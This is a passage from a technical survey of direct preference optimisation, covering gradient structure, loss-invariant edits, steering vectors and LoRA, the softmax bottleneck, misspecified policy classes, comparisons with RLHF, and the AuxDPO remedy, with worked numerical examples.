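The parameters affect the DPO loss only through the log-probabilities of stored tokens. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of these log-probabilities. In DPO, every token of the preferred response has weight $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$, and every token of the dispreferred response has the same weight with the opposite sign. Razin and colleagues write DPO, IPO and SLiC as functions of the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so these losses differ in the size of the weight but share the token gradients. SimPO also divides each weight by the length of the response.

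A token's log-probability is $\ln p(v) = w_v \cdot h - \ln \sum_u \exp(w_u \cdot h)$. Differentiating the first term with respect to the hidden state $h$ gives $w_v$. Differentiating the second gives the average unembedding vector, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the hidden state, the table of derivatives of each number in $h$ with respect to each trainable parameter. With the output layer fixed,

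$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(v \mid \text{text}) = J^\top (w_v - \bar{w}), \qquad \bar{w} = \sum_u p(u \mid \text{text})\, w_u$$

A small edit $\delta$ moves the hidden state by $J\delta$. The token gains probability if that movement has a positive inner product with $w_v - \bar{w}$. When the token's probability is already near 1, $\bar{w}$ nearly equals $w_v$, so the token contributes little to the gradient. If the output layer is trainable too, the gradient also has entries $(1 - p(v))\,h$ for the token's own vector and $-p(u)\,h$ for the vector of every other token $u$.

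Now write $g = \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$ for a pair. The edit changes the pair's margin by about $g \cdot \delta$, and it lowers the loss to first order exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\; g \cdot \delta\big] > 0$$

At the start of training every weight is one half, and the condition is simply that the average margin must rise.

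### Edits that leave the loss unchanged

Gopalan and colleagues collect the gradients in a matrix $A$, with a row for each parameter and a column for each possible prompt-response pair. The column for $(x, y)$ holds $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, evaluated at the reference model. To first order, $A^\top \delta$ lists the change that a parameter edit $\delta$ makes to the log-probability of every response, and $\beta A^\top \delta$ lists the implicit rewards.

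In one example, a single parameter $\theta$ gives three responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At $\theta = 0$, the matrix of log-probability derivatives is the row $(1, -1, 0)$. Raising $\theta$ by 0.1 therefore adds about 0.1 nats to the first response's log-probability, subtracts about 0.1 from the second's and leaves the third's almost unchanged. A small edit to this model cannot raise the first response relative to the third without lowering the second. The theorems on limited policy classes build on constraints of this kind.

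The linear approximation is accurate near the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a large enough $\beta$ makes its error arbitrarily small, because the trained model then stays close to its starting point. At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, $A$ describes the first steps of a run better than its end. Their paper also uses the term "null space", but for vectors of rewards. Here the relevant vectors are parameter changes $\delta$ for which $A^\top \delta$ is zero, or has zeros or ties in the entries that the loss uses.

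Some edits change internal states without changing any output, so that $A^\top \delta = 0$. In an attention layer, for example, doubling the matrix that produces the value vectors and halving the matrix that follows it doubles the values but leaves the layer's output the same. Adding one fixed vector to all unembedding vectors also leaves the token probabilities unchanged, because it shifts every score by the same amount. Changing the last hidden state $h$, however, usually does change the output. In a model with far more tokens than hidden dimensions, the differences between unembedding vectors normally span the whole hidden space, so any change in $h$ changes some token's probability.

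Other edits change outputs, but only in contexts that the data lack. Suppose every stored response begins with "Yes" or "No", but the model tends to begin with "Well". The loss doesn't use any hidden state that follows an opening "Well", so an edit that affected only those states could make the rest of the model's answer better, worse or unintelligible without changing the loss. In practice, contexts share parameters, so it is hard to confine an edit to those states completely, but an edit can come close.

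Other edits raise or lower the log-probabilities of both responses by the same amount. The two entries of $A^\top \delta$ are then equal and cancel in the margin. If both responses begin "The capital is", the log-probabilities of those three words appear in both sums and cancel exactly for every setting of the parameters. The loss on such pairs therefore doesn't directly train the model to open its answers this way or to avoid doing so.

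Independent directions that leave every margin unchanged to first order far outnumber the rest. For a dataset of 60,000 pairs, keeping the margins unchanged imposes at most 60,000 linear conditions of the form $g \cdot \delta = 0$. A model with 7 billion trainable parameters therefore has at least 6,999,940,000 independent directions that satisfy all of them.

Plain gradient descent does not move the parameters in those directions, because its step is a weighted sum of the vectors $g$, which are all perpendicular to them. (Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each parameter's update separately, so its step is generally not perpendicular to them.) The gradient descent step still changes the text the model writes. A step $\eta g$ changes the log-probability of an unrelated response $z$ by about $\eta\, g \cdot \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$, which is rarely zero.

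### One token and three candidates

When each response is a single token, both tokens follow the same text and share a hidden state. The normalising sum in the softmax is then the same for both, and it cancels:

$$\ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \ln \pi(y^- \mid x) = h \cdot (w_{y^+} - w_{y^-})$$

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, use this identity to describe DPO as pushing the hidden state in one direction. If the output layer is fixed and an edit moves the hidden state by $\Delta h$, the log-ratio margin is exactly $\Delta h \cdot (w_{y^+} - w_{y^-})$. Movement perpendicular to that difference, however large, does not change the loss.

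Suppose a model's vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding vectors $(1,0)$ for "Yes", $(-1,0)$ for "No" and $(0,1)$ for "Maybe". "Yes" is the preferred response and "No" is the rejected one, and the "Yes" vector minus the "No" vector is $(2,0)$. The reference model's hidden state is $(0.5, 0)$, and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Movement of the hidden state | Loss | Yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
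| none | 0.693 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| (0, 3) | 0.693 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| (1, 0) | 0.598 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| (1, 3) | 0.598 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The movement $(0,3)$ does not change the loss, but it raises the probability of "Maybe" from 31% to 90%. The movements $(1,0)$ and $(1,3)$ give the same loss, but greedy decoding produces "Yes" after the first and "Maybe" after the second. When "Maybe" gains probability, the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" shrink by the same factor, so the gain does not affect their ratio.

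If the hidden state itself were trainable, training would not end up at "Maybe", because gradient descent would move the hidden state along $(2,0)$ and make "Yes" the most likely token. As a simplification, Razin and colleagues treat both the hidden state and the unembedding vectors as trainable in their theory. They prove that another token's log-probability then changes in proportion to the inner product of its unembedding vector with $w_{y^+} - w_{y^-}$, apart from a term common to all the other tokens. For "Maybe", that inner product is zero.

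In a real model, the hidden state can move only in ways the parameters allow. Suppose the only trainable parameter, $t$, moves the hidden state by $t \cdot (1,3)$. The margin is $2t$, so gradient descent steadily raises $t$. At $t = 10$, the loss has fallen to 0.127 and the model almost always answers "Maybe". No value of $t$ gives "Yes" a probability above 0.52. A falling loss therefore doesn't rule out a capacity limit, since training can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero even though no policy in the class reliably answers "Yes".

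### Where longer responses diverge

For longer responses, the identity holds only at the first position where they differ. Suppose the two responses are "I can help with that" and "I cannot help with that", and each word is a token. The word "I" cancels. At the second word the responses still share their context, and the gap there is $h \cdot (w_{\text{can}} - w_{\text{cannot}})$. The remaining words are the same in both responses but follow different text, so their hidden states and normalising sums differ, and the cancellation fails. Jafari and colleagues also note that the rest of the gap after the split is an ordinary sum of token log-probabilities, which no single direction determines.

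An edit that raises an unrelated token everywhere, like the one that favoured "Maybe", takes probability from every stored token after the split, so it generally does change the loss. But it may lower the loss when it should raise it. Suppose such an edit lowers the log-probability of each stored token by 0.01 nats, and the preferred response has 120 tokens while the dispreferred one has 200. The log-probability of the preferred response falls by 1.2 nats and that of the dispreferred one by 2. The margin is 0.8, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.654, although the edit has taught the model nothing about the preference. With the lengths reversed, the same edit would raise the loss.

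### Vectors, biases and low-rank adapters

Developers often train only a small part of a model, or a small addition to it. The simplest addition is a constant vector $b$ added to the last hidden state in every context. This changes each token's score by $w_v \cdot b$, which is the same in every context. Such a vector can make "Yes" more likely relative to "No", or favour the token that ends a response, but it cannot favour "Yes" after one question and "No" after another.

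If "Yes" is preferred in half of the pairs and "No" in the other half, the vector gives margins of $+m$ and $-m$. The average loss is lowest at $m = 0$, so it stays at 0.693. If the split is 70 to 30, the best vector lowers the loss to 0.611 by raising the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" by about 8.5 nats on every question. On a question where the model correctly favoured "No" by 99 to 1, it would now answer "Yes" about 98% of the time.

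Adding a constant bonus to a token's logit can still affect behaviour unevenly. Two extra nats raise the token's probability from 0.001 to 0.007 in one context and from 0.40 to 0.83 in another. The vector changes answers where two tokens were nearly tied but not where one token was far ahead, which may look like sensitivity to context.

An output bias adds a separate learned number to each token's logit, so it has as many parameters as the vocabulary has tokens. The vector has only as many parameters as the hidden state has dimensions, and when it raises one token's logit, it also raises the logits of tokens with similar unembedding vectors. But the output bias adds the same amounts in every context, so it is no better than the vector at affecting some contexts differently from others.

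When a vector or bias is added at an earlier layer, its effect passes through attention and other nonlinear steps, so the resulting shift at the output can depend on the text. How much it varies in practice is less clear. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studies vectors trained with reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, vectors at most layers shifted the final hidden state in a similar average direction, while a vector at the last layer produced a distinctly different shift. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the top tokens for the last-layer vector included "To", "So" and "For", which is consistent with a fixed bonus for certain words. But averages over many texts would hide any variation from one text to the next.

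Preference losses can train such vectors directly. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) does so with an objective modelled on DPO, whereas older methods averaged the difference in activations between preferred and dispreferred examples. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the log-odds of a preference as roughly linear in the strength of the added vector, within a limited range. The slope is the vector's inner product with a preference direction, so it is zero when the two are perpendicular. This has the same form as the single-token identity, but the model assumes one direction for a whole concept.

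A proposition in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) goes further and equates one gradient step of preference learning with adding a vector at each layer. Each layer's vector is the average, over the preference pairs, of $w_{y^+} - w_{y^-}$ carried back to that layer through the transposed Jacobian. The proof uses a loss without the logistic function, but this matters little because DPO's first step weights all pairs equally anyway. A larger reservation is that the proof differentiates with respect to the hidden representations rather than the weights. The equivalence is exact for a model whose only trainable parameters are the added vectors, but a step on ordinary weights shifts the representations by different amounts in different contexts.

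Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps that dependence on context with few extra parameters. It freezes a weight matrix $M$ and adds $PQ^\top$ to it, where $P$ and $Q$ each have a small number $r$ of columns. With $r = 1$, these matrices are vectors $p$ and $q$, and an input $z$ to the layer produces the extra output $p\,(q \cdot z)$. The direction $p$ is fixed, but the amount $q \cdot z$ depends on the input and can change sign. If $q \cdot z$ is positive after one question and negative after another, a rank-one adapter can favour "Yes" in the first case and "No" in the second, which no constant vector added at the last hidden state can do.

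Jafari and colleagues put such adapters on all four matrices of each attention layer and trained them with DPO. They point out that each adapter's direct output stays in a subspace of at most $r$ dimensions, whatever the text, but that the effect on the whole model is richer. An attention score is, up to scaling, the inner product of a query and a key vector. Editing both vectors adds three terms: the old query times the change in the key, the change in the query times the old key, and the product of the two changes. These scores decide how much each earlier token influences the next one, and the effects compound over the layers. We therefore can't infer what the edited model can do from an adapter's rank, and need experiments that compare kinds of edit.

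### The softmax bottleneck

Even with every parameter trainable, the output layer limits the distributions that a model can produce. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes this limit using a table of the model's scores, with a row for each context and a column for each token. If the hidden state has $D$ dimensions, this table is a product of two matrices with inner dimension $D$, so its rank is at most $D$. Turning scores into log-probabilities subtracts one number from each row, which can raise the rank by at most one. If the table of true log-probabilities has a rank above $D + 1$, the model must be wrong in at least one context, however powerful the network below the output layer is.

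That natural language has such a high rank is a hypothesis, because nobody has the true table. Yang, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous proof is difficult, but they argue that the words that can follow "north", for example, depend on context in too many subtle ways for a few hundred basic patterns to cover. They also built a model that avoids the limit by averaging several softmax distributions. On a standard test set it reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of 54.4, against 57.3 for the comparable earlier model, with slightly fewer parameters.

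A one-dimensional example shows how the limit can stop a preference loss from falling. Suppose three tokens have unembeddings −1, 0 and 1, and the data prefer the middle token to each of the others after the same prompt. Moving the hidden state by $\Delta h$ gives one pair a margin of $\Delta h$ and the other a margin of $-\Delta h$. With the output layer fixed, the average loss cannot fall below 0.693, and no hidden state makes the middle token the single most likely one.

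A second dimension is enough for a model to rank any token first. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that with $D \geq 2$ a model can give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision and for any vocabulary size. This is possible when the unembedding vectors lie at different points on a circle. A hidden state of length zero gives every token the same probability, and lengthening it in the direction of one token's vector raises that token's probability continuously towards 1, through every value that a most likely token can have. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, consider the top $m$ tokens instead of only the first. Their bounds imply that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for rather large $m$.

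The bottleneck therefore does not obstruct preference training on any one single-token pair with distinct unembedding vectors, because the hidden state can move any distance along their difference. It also does not seem to constrain the fairly probable tokens that make up most generated text. However, the loss also includes the log-probabilities of stored tokens that are very unlikely under the model, and results about the top $m$ tokens do not cover those. The bottleneck could therefore restrict margins more than behaviour, but these three papers do not test this.

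### Does the output layer also block gradients?

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer hampers training even when it does not limit what a model can express. Backpropagation starts with a gradient that has one entry per vocabulary token, perhaps 100,000 in total, and the output layer compresses it to the few thousand dimensions of the hidden state. They found that this compression removes 95–99% of the gradient's norm in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. They then trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss with about a sixteenth as many training tokens.

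*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) already lists the gradient bottleneck as background knowledge, alongside the older bottleneck. But the low-rank output layer in the rank experiment restricts both the gradient sent back and the scores the model can produce. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated these effects by leaving the output layer intact and reducing only the rank of the gradient sent back. In a small model trained on Wikipedia text, halving the gradient's rank raised validation loss by 0.06, while halving the output layer's rank raised it by 0.18.

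Murugan also questions a second experiment by Godey and Artzi, in which models failed to learn a language of endlessly repeated symbols once the vocabulary was large. With 131,072 symbols, the training data held only about five independent sequences per symbol, which alone might explain the failure. Murugan's models had at most 2.3 million parameters, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown. The control is still the better test of cause because it varies one thing at a time.

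Neither paper trains with a preference loss, whose gradient has a different form. At the position where two responses diverge, the gradient with respect to the scores has only two non-zero entries, equal and opposite, for the two competing tokens. Backpropagation through the output layer compresses this gradient into a multiple of $w_{y^+} - w_{y^-}$, which contains all the first-order information about how changing the hidden state affects the loss. The part removed by this compression describes changes to the scores that no small change in the hidden state could produce.

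That part of the gradient still has an effect if the output layer is trainable, because it changes the unembedding vectors. When Murugan deleted it from the output layer's update in an even smaller model, validation loss rose by 0.63. LoRA on the attention matrices alone leaves the output layer frozen, so that part has no effect. Losing it may do little harm, because fine-tuning starts with a pretrained output layer, whereas Murugan trained from scratch.

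### When a zero slope still leaves room to improve

Conclusions from $A$ and $g$ apply only to small edits. An edit $\delta$ with $g \cdot \delta = 0$ on every pair has no first-order effect on the loss, but it may have a second-order effect, or it may have no effect until it reaches a certain size.

Suppose two parameters $u$ and $v$ both start at zero and move the hidden state in the three-token example by $(uv, 0)$. Changing only one of them has no effect, however large the change. Both derivatives are therefore zero, and gradient descent never changes either parameter. Yet setting $u = v = 1$ moves the hidden state by $(1,0)$, lowers the loss to 0.598 and raises the probability of "Yes" to 79%. This is an optimisation failure, because the better setting lies within the policy class. A LoRA adapter with both thin matrices at zero would be stuck in the same way, which is why the standard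 method starts one at random and only the other at zero.

Thresholds have a similar effect. Some networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If such a unit's input is −2 in every stored context, raising its bias by 1 changes nothing, but raising it by 3 makes its output positive and may change every margin. Most current language models use smoother units, so the smaller edit would have a slight effect instead of none.

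For single-token pairs and a constant vector added at the last hidden state, a zero gradient proves that no other choice of vector would give a lower loss. Every margin is a linear function of the vector, and the DPO loss is a convex function of the margin, so the loss is convex in the vector and any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. With evenly split "Yes" and "No" pairs, for example, no vector of any size lowers the loss. This guarantee does not hold for longer responses, because their log-probabilities after the two responses diverge are not linear in the vector. It also does not hold for adapters or for edits to earlier layers, where a zero gradient could result from either a capacity limit or an optimisation failure.

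## Theorems about perfect optimisation with a limited policy class

Several theorems assume that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, which rules out an optimisation failure. Most also assume unlimited data, so that the share of labels favouring each response in a pair equals the true probability that it is preferred. Under both assumptions, a bad result must come from the policy class, the loss or the choice of pairs.

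### DPO as a projection

Suppose a true reward $r^*$ generates the labels through the Bradley–Terry formula. For one pair of responses, let $p$ be the true probability that a rater picks the first, and let $q$ be the probability that follows from the model's implicit rewards. The expected DPO loss on this pair is

$$-p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q) = H(p) + d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ reflects disagreement among raters and does not depend on the model. The second term is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no predictions, and it is zero only when $q = p$. Minimising the DPO loss therefore minimises the sum of these divergences, each weighted by how many times raters compared the pair.

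Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as a projection. It selects the reward closest to the true reward among those the policy class can express, and the comparison counts determine how distance is measured. If the class can express the true reward, the distance is zero whatever the counts, and DPO finds the same policy as RLHF. Otherwise, fitting one pair better makes the fit on another worse, and the most frequently compared pairs have the most influence on the result.

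### Three responses and one parameter

Their main example uses the one-parameter model from the previous section. It has one prompt with a middling, a best and a worst response, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0 respectively. The model gives these responses weights of $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and the reference model has $\theta = 0$.

| $\theta$ | Middling | Best | Worst | Expected reward |
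|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| −0.5 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |

Developers would want a negative $\theta$. Whether DPO produces one depends on the gaps between implicit rewards, and a single parameter cannot make all three gaps match the true ones.

| Pair | True reward gap | Gap the model can express | Value of $\beta\theta$ that fits |
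|---|---|---|---|
| Middling minus best | −1 | $2\beta\theta$ | −0.5 |
| Middling minus worst | 1 | $\beta\theta$ | 1 |
| Best minus worst | 2 | $-\beta\theta$ | −2 |

The loss is convex in $\beta\theta$, so its slope at zero shows on which side the minimum lies. Working out that slope gives an exact condition. DPO moves $\theta$ in the wrong direction when

$$n_{\text{middling, worst}} > 2\, n_{\text{middling, best}} + 1.65\, n_{\text{best, worst}}$$

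where each $n$ is a comparison count. At $\beta = 1$, the minimum is at $\theta = -0.5$ if raters compare only the middling response with the best one. It is at $\theta = 0.5$ if they compare the middling response with the worst about 13 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. All the labels are honest in both cases.

Gopalan and colleagues ran the example with 50 comparisons of the middling and worst responses and 5 of each of the other pairs. DPO ended at $\theta = 0.40$ with an expected reward of 0.895. IPO and DPOP, a DPO variant with a penalty that keeps the preferred response's log-probability up, both ended at 0.10, so all three methods moved the wrong way. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO ended at −0.43 and the expected reward rose to 1.17.

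In two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model, the expected reward cannot fall like this, whatever the policy class. The reference model has a KL penalty of zero, so its score on the RLHF objective is its expected reward. The optimum scores at least as high even after its own penalty is subtracted, so its expected reward is at least as high too.

In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk on this work, Gopalan (2025) said that one cannot in general predict whether the outcome will be good or bad. The inequality predicts it in this example only because we know the true rewards, which developers do not.

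### Coverage and the source of the pairs

An older explanation of DPO's failures concerns coverage, which means roughly that the data include every response a trained model might favour. As Gopalan and colleagues summarise it, *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy only if no policy in the class makes any response more than $C$ times as probable as the reference model does, for some fixed $C$. Without such a limit, a policy can be far from the reference model even when its implicit reward is close to the true one.

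Gopalan and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether DPO would ever return the policy in that counterexample. They add that coverage is not enough in any case, because DPO fails in their own example even though $C = 3$. The reference model there gives each response a probability of one third, so no policy can more than triple the probability of any response.

This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, since a condition can be necessary without being sufficient. A guarantee reported by Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, shows what else DPO needs. With $N$ preference pairs, the trained policy falls short of the best value of the RLHF objective by at most a constant times

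$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\max}\, R^2 e^{4R} \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $C^{\max}$ measures coverage, $R$ is the largest possible reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. If $C^{\max}$ is finite, the bound goes to zero as the amount of data grows. This result assumes that the policy class contains the RLHF optimum for every bounded reward. Viano and colleagues call this assumption standard, and the derivation of DPO also requires it, but the three-response example violates it.

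This failure also requires skewed data. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the counts 50, 5 and 5 imply that the best response makes up 1 in 21 draws (about 5%) and the other two are equally common. As long as those two remain equally common, DPO moves the wrong way once the best response makes up less than about 12% of draws. The uniform reference model would produce the best response 33% of the time, so the failing dataset cannot come from that model, although pairs do come from it in the paper's general set-up.

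The source of the pairs matters beyond this example. When reward gaps are small, $d_{\mathrm{KL}}(\sigma(a) \,\|\, \sigma(b))$ is about $(a-b)^2/8$, which turns DPO into a least-squares fit. Let $t = (1, -1, 0)$ be the derivatives of the three log-probabilities at the reference model. The best fit is

$$\beta\theta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r^*, t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)}$$

with the covariance and variance taken over the distribution that supplied the pairs. For large $\beta$, the RLHF optimum follows the same formula, except that the distribution is always the reference model's. DPO and RLHF therefore nearly agree, even with a limited policy class, if the reference model supplies the pairs, $\beta$ is large and the reward gaps are small. With several parameters, matrices replace the covariance and variance, but the argument is the same.

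For example, suppose the reference model gives the middling, best and worst responses probabilities of 10/21, 1/21 and 10/21. The formula and the full DPO loss both give $\beta\theta = 0.40$. At $\beta = 1$, DPO raises the expected reward from 0.57 to 0.64, although the probability of the best response falls from 4.8% to 2.6%. RLHF would also lower that probability at this $\beta$. A strongly negative $\theta$ would favour the best response and raise the expected reward to about 1.9 at $\theta = -5$, but at $\beta = 1$ the KL penalty outweighs the gain. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is small enough for RLHF to move towards a strongly negative $\theta$, while DPO still moves towards the middling response.

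Developers can therefore reduce this kind of failure by collecting preferences on the reference model's own responses. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues' summarising model became stable once its training pairs came from the model itself, though their experiment wasn't designed to test this.

### When RLHF does better and when DPO does

In another example with the same one-parameter class, DPO leaves the model unchanged from the reference. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give the first two responses the same reward $r > 0$ and the third a reward of zero. The reference model is uniform, and raters compare every pair equally often. Comparisons between the first and third responses favour a positive $\theta$, and comparisons between the second and third favour a negative one by the same amount. The loss is lowest at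 $\theta = 0$ for any $r$ and $\beta$, so the model still gives the zero-reward response a third of the time.

RLHF can do better, because moving $\theta$ far in either direction concentrates probability on one of the good responses and nearly eliminates the bad one. Setting the derivative of the RLHF objective to zero shows that this is worth the KL penalty when $\beta < r/3$. With $r = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum is at $\theta \approx 10$ or $-10$, where the bad response has a probability of less than 0.01%. Assuming perfect optimisation favours RLHF here, because its objective also has a zero gradient at $\theta = 0$ and a real reinforcement-learning run would need sampling noise to get away from that point.

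Gopalan and colleagues call this example degenerate because it depends on symmetry. If raters compared the bad response with one good response more often than with the other, DPO would move towards that good response. Their own example does not depend on such a precise balance.

Shi and colleagues then reverse the restriction. They let the policy class contain every distribution but require the reward model to give the third response the average of the other two rewards. The best-fitting reward model now gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF returns the reference model. DPO needs no separate reward model and finds the optimum. The general results compare policies by their expected true reward minus the KL penalty:

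| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Does the policy class contain the optimum? | Result under perfect optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF at least as good |
| No | Yes | DPO at least as good |
| No | No | Equal if both classes express the same rewards, otherwise either can win |

The last row qualifies what the other results imply about limited policies, because RLHF makes the same mistake as DPO if its reward model has the same limits as the policy's implicit reward. In the three-response example, RLHF avoids the reversal because its reward model can, by assumption, express rewards of 1, 2 and 0.

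Shi and colleagues also study online DPO, which collects new preferences on the current model's responses during training. It can outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward and policy classes have the same limits. But in the symmetric example, online DPO also leaves the model unchanged, even with a sampling scheme designed to match the RLHF objective.

Shi and colleagues also argue that a policy has more to learn than a reward model. A reward model scores finished responses, but a policy must account, at each token, for what the reference model is likely to write afterwards. Suppose the reference model reaches a correct answer 50% of the time after one opening word and 10% of the time after another, and a correct answer earns a reward of $2\beta$. The optimal policy multiplies each opening word's reference probability by a factor proportional to the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over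 the reference model's possible endings, which is 4.19 for the first word and 1.64 for the second. The odds of the first word therefore rise by a factor of 2.6, although neither word earns any reward on its own. The policy has to learn this shift, while a reward model only has to recognise a correct answer. They conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size.

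A related result shows that, with finite data, DPO can have a larger error than a reward model. In a task with two-token responses and $d$ features, of which only $k$ matter to the first token's reward, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of order $k \ln d / n$ after $n$ comparisons. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, because the policy's target combines the reward with the reference model's behaviour and is no longer sparse. With 1,000 features and $k = 10$, the numerators are roughly 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. The theorem fixes the parameters for the second token, and the faster rate needs an estimator that searches over sets of features. A more practical estimator has a weaker guarantee.

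Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using prompts from a safety dataset. They used an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and the reward model by training only its last block and output head. RLHF did better than online DPO with the weak policy and the exact reward, and DPO did better with the full policy and the weak reward model, as predicted in the table. With both weakened, RLHF did worse.

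The first of these results is hard to attribute to the policy class, because RLHF optimised the same scorer that judged the outcome. RLHF also had a clear advantage at large reward scales when the policy was fully trainable. Shi and colleagues attribute this advantage to how online DPO approximates the RLHF objective. They acknowledge that the models are small and point to larger published comparisons. For example, they suggest that DPO outperformed reinforcement learning in one of Rafailov and colleagues' experiments because the reward model was weak.

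### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy starts from the fact that different rewards can lead RLHF to the same policy. For large $\beta$, adding a quantity $\delta(x,y)$ to the reward of each response leaves the RLHF optimum unchanged if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

In the three-response example, this holds whenever $\delta$ is the same for the middling and best responses. The true rewards then split into two parts:

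$$(1, 2, 0) = (-0.5,\; 0.5,\; 0) + (1.5,\; 1.5,\; 0)$$

The policy class can express the first part, with $\beta\theta = -0.5$, and the second part satisfies the condition on $\delta$.

AuxDPO adds such a $\delta$ to the implicit reward in the DPO loss and trains it together with the model. The combined reward can match all three true gaps, so the minimum no longer depends on the comparison counts. In the run with counts of 50, 5 and 5, AuxDPO ended at $\theta = -0.50$ with an expected reward of 1.20. In effect, $\delta$ accounts for the worst response's distance from the other two, while the gap between the middling and best responses determines $\theta$.

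For a language model, AuxDPO stores one auxiliary number for each response in each pair and adds a penalty to the loss when these numbers violate the condition. The largest reported test fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B. The next table shows the percentage of generated answers that were correct on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each.

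| Training data | Base model | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| 80% of MMLU-Pro | 25.4 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, DPO scored below the base model in several subjects. In history, the base model scored 38.1%, DPO 32.6% and AuxDPO 47.4%. In a separate test of whether models gave correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones, AuxDPO did best in nearly every setting. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback, where IPO improved by 14.6% and AuxDPO by 12.5%.

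These are the developers' own tests of their method. They show that AuxDPO improved accuracy in this set-up, but not that it did so by correcting misspecification. UltraFeedback contains general preferences, not exam questions, so some of the gain in exam accuracy could come from better answer formatting. None of the other methods in the comparison has auxiliary numbers for individual responses. Training these numbers without the theory's condition on $\delta$ would be a useful control, because it would show whether the gain comes from that condition or from the extra flexibility.

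The condition also works differently in a large model than in the example. The 8-billion-parameter run had at most about 680,000 auxiliary numbers, two for each of roughly 340,000 pairs. The gradients for that many distinct responses are almost certainly linearly independent in a space of 8 billion dimensions. If they are, only $\delta = 0$ meets the condition exactly on the training data, so AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO.

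Gopalan and colleagues avoid this outcome by applying the penalty to small batches separately and adding a term that favours larger auxiliary numbers. The numbers can then be non-zero, but they no longer satisfy the condition that the theorem relies on. If gradients for different responses are nearly perpendicular, the batch penalty mostly shrinks each number separately. AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

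### From large $\beta$ to large networks

The theory behind AuxDPO replaces the model's log-probabilities with their linear approximation at the reference model. The next table shows how much this approximation matters in the three-response example with the counts 50, 5 and 5.

| $\beta$ | DPO's $\theta$ | Exact RLHF optimum | Linearised RLHF optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.053 | −0.05 |
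| 1 | 0.40 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | −20 | −5 |

DPO moves in the wrong direction even when $\beta$ is small. Differences between implicit rewards are exactly linear in $\theta$ for this model, so the best $\beta\theta$ is 0.40 whatever $\beta$ is. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best response has a probability of about 0.03% under DPO and almost 100% under RLHF. The linear approximation does affect AuxDPO, the remedy, which aims for the linearised optimum. That optimum is only half the distance to the exact one at $\beta = 1$ and a quarter of the distance at $\beta = 0.1$, although the resulting policy chooses the best response more than 99% of the time in both cases.

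The approximation fails differently in Shi and colleagues' symmetric example, where the linearised RLHF optimum is always $\theta = 0$, the same as DPO's. This is correct for $\beta \geq r/3$, but below that value the actual RLHF optimum moves away from the reference model, and a local analysis does not show this difference between RLHF and DPO.

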